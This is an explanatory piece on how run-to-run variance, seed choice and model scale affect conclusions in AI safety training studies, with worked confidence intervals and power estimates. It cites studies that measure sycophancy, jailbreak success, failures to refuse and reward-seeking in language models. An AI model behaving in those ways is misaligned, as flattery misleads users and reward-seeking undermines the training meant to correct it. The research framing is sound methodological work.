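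*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that results from a single seed can be misleading. It compares RepNoise and BECON, two methods meant to keep a model safe when someone later fine-tunes it on harmful data. The table gives harmful scores after 20 passes through that data, where lower is better.

| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
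| BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |

RepNoise beat BECON by almost 12 points on the first seed but did worse by almost 7 points on average across seeds. The ranking by average is also uncertain because RepNoise's results varied so much between seeds. A developer who can train only once might still prefer BECON for its consistency.

Training with several seeds on one base model doesn't show whether a method works on others. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) used three seeds on Llama 3.1 8B and one seed on each of two other models. In one condition, a measure of whether the model stops after a user tells it it is wrong rose by 12.5, 11.5 and 11.1 across the three Llama seeds, but by 1.9 on Qwen3 8B. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tested its method on five base models and looked for a consistent direction,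 because the size of the effect was expected to vary.

Tuning a method also differs from repeating it. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond the same way with and without a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong opinion. For each method, they tried several learning rates and ranked the resulting models on validation data. This is a reasonable way to find a good model, but a fair comparison requires the same number of tries for each method. If two methods are equally good and their runs have a standard deviation of 3.7 points, the best of five runs of one will beat a single run of the other by about 4.3 points on average.

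### An example with three runs each

Suppose three runs of method A give attack success rates of 12%, 9% and 18% under emotional pressure, and three runs of method B give 8%, 13% and 10%. The averages are 13.0% and 10.3%, so B looks 2.7 points better.

The variances between runs are 21 for A and 6.3 for B, in squared percentage points, so the standard error of the difference is √(21/3 + 6.3/3), or 3.0 points. Because six runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96. The 2.78 comes from the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom (six runs minus the two estimated averages). The interval runs from −5.7 to +11.0 points. Without the assumption that both methods vary equally, it would be about −7 to +12 points.

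Suppose two teams each train one model with method A and one with method B, then test each model on 2,000 separate prompts. One team gets attack success rates of 18% for A and 10% for B, and the other gets 9% and 13%. The 95% confidence intervals for A minus B are about 6 to 10 points for the first team and −6 to −2 points for the second. Both differences are highly significant, in opposite directions, and both can be correct about the models the teams trained.

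The next table shows how the interval would narrow if further runs kept the same averages and spread.

| Runs per method | 95% interval for A minus B |
|---|---|
| 3 | −5.7 to +11.0 points |
| 5 | −2.7 to +8.1 points |
| 10 | −0.8 to +6.1 points |
| 20 | +0.3 to +5.0 points |

A researcher would need about 31 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.7 points, and about ten to have the same chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

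Pairing runs can help if the two runs in each pair share something that affects both results, such as the same pretrained model. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), a study of training models to repair structured workflows, used eight training seeds for each method and tested the eight paired differences. The p-value in this test is how often randomly reversing the signs of the differences gives an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. Three pairs allow only eight combinations of signs, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six pairs.

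### When a second run costs too much

Training a large model from scratch twice is often infeasible. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* cites a figure of about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, for one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, or about 20 months on a single chip. Fine-tuning can be much cheaper. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI $17.42 for each run of GPT-4o mini on Alpaca, so five runs cost less than $90.

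Researchers can repeat the whole training process on small models and use the spread in results as a guide to the spread for a large model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* did this with 150 models of 1 billion parameters. It used 25 sets of pretraining data, with three pretraining seeds for each set and two safety training seeds for each pretraining run. Comparing one model from each of two data sets ranked the sets differently from their six-model averages 23.4% of the time. Using three pretraining runs instead of one reduced the standard error of a data set's average from 3.4 to 2.0 points.

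However, a method that outperforms others on small models may do worse than them on large ones. Irpan and colleagues compared their training method with one that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The latter was extremely effective against sycophancy on Gemma 2 2B, their smallest model, but did worst on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The spread between runs may also change with model size.

A developer can keep one pretrained model and repeat the safety training with new seeds. In the study of 150 models, the data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the seed of the later training for 19%. A developer who repeats only the later training would therefore see a little over a third of the variance between models trained on the same data. Starting both methods from the same pretrained model cancels some of the variance from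 pretraining, but one method may suit that model unusually well.

Claims about particular attacks are even less reliable. The same jailbreak template, out of 91, was the most effective on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in the later seed, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. A developer who trains against the most effective template on one model may therefore miss the one that works best on the next.

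In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem within fine-tuning. They made a model sycophantic and then trained a series of models, each on the previous one's answers. In one series, sycophancy rose by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The increase recurred in 5 of 10 attempts when they kept the first sycophantic model and repeated the later steps with new seeds, but in none of 10 when they also retrained the first model.

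Some researchers save money by repeating only one setting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained most of its models once but repeated one setting five times, because its results had varied unusually widely in earlier work. The paper notes that this doesn't measure the variation in other settings or models. The spread can indeed differ greatly even within one study. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), which trained image generators, the training seed explained 6% of the variance in unsafe images under one condition and 55% under another.

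A company can test the model it plans to release without training a second one, because its users will use only that model. The result can support a decision to release the model, but it can't show that the training method caused the improvement or that the next model trained this way will be as safe.

A single run can still be strong evidence when the effect is very large. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) trained tutoring models once per condition and found the same failure in 100% of cases at every setting, including on 200 new cases. The choice of seed is unlikely to explain that result. The paper doesn't interpret small differences between the settings. But differences that look large can also mislead. RepNoise's harmful score varied by almost 29 points across three seeds.
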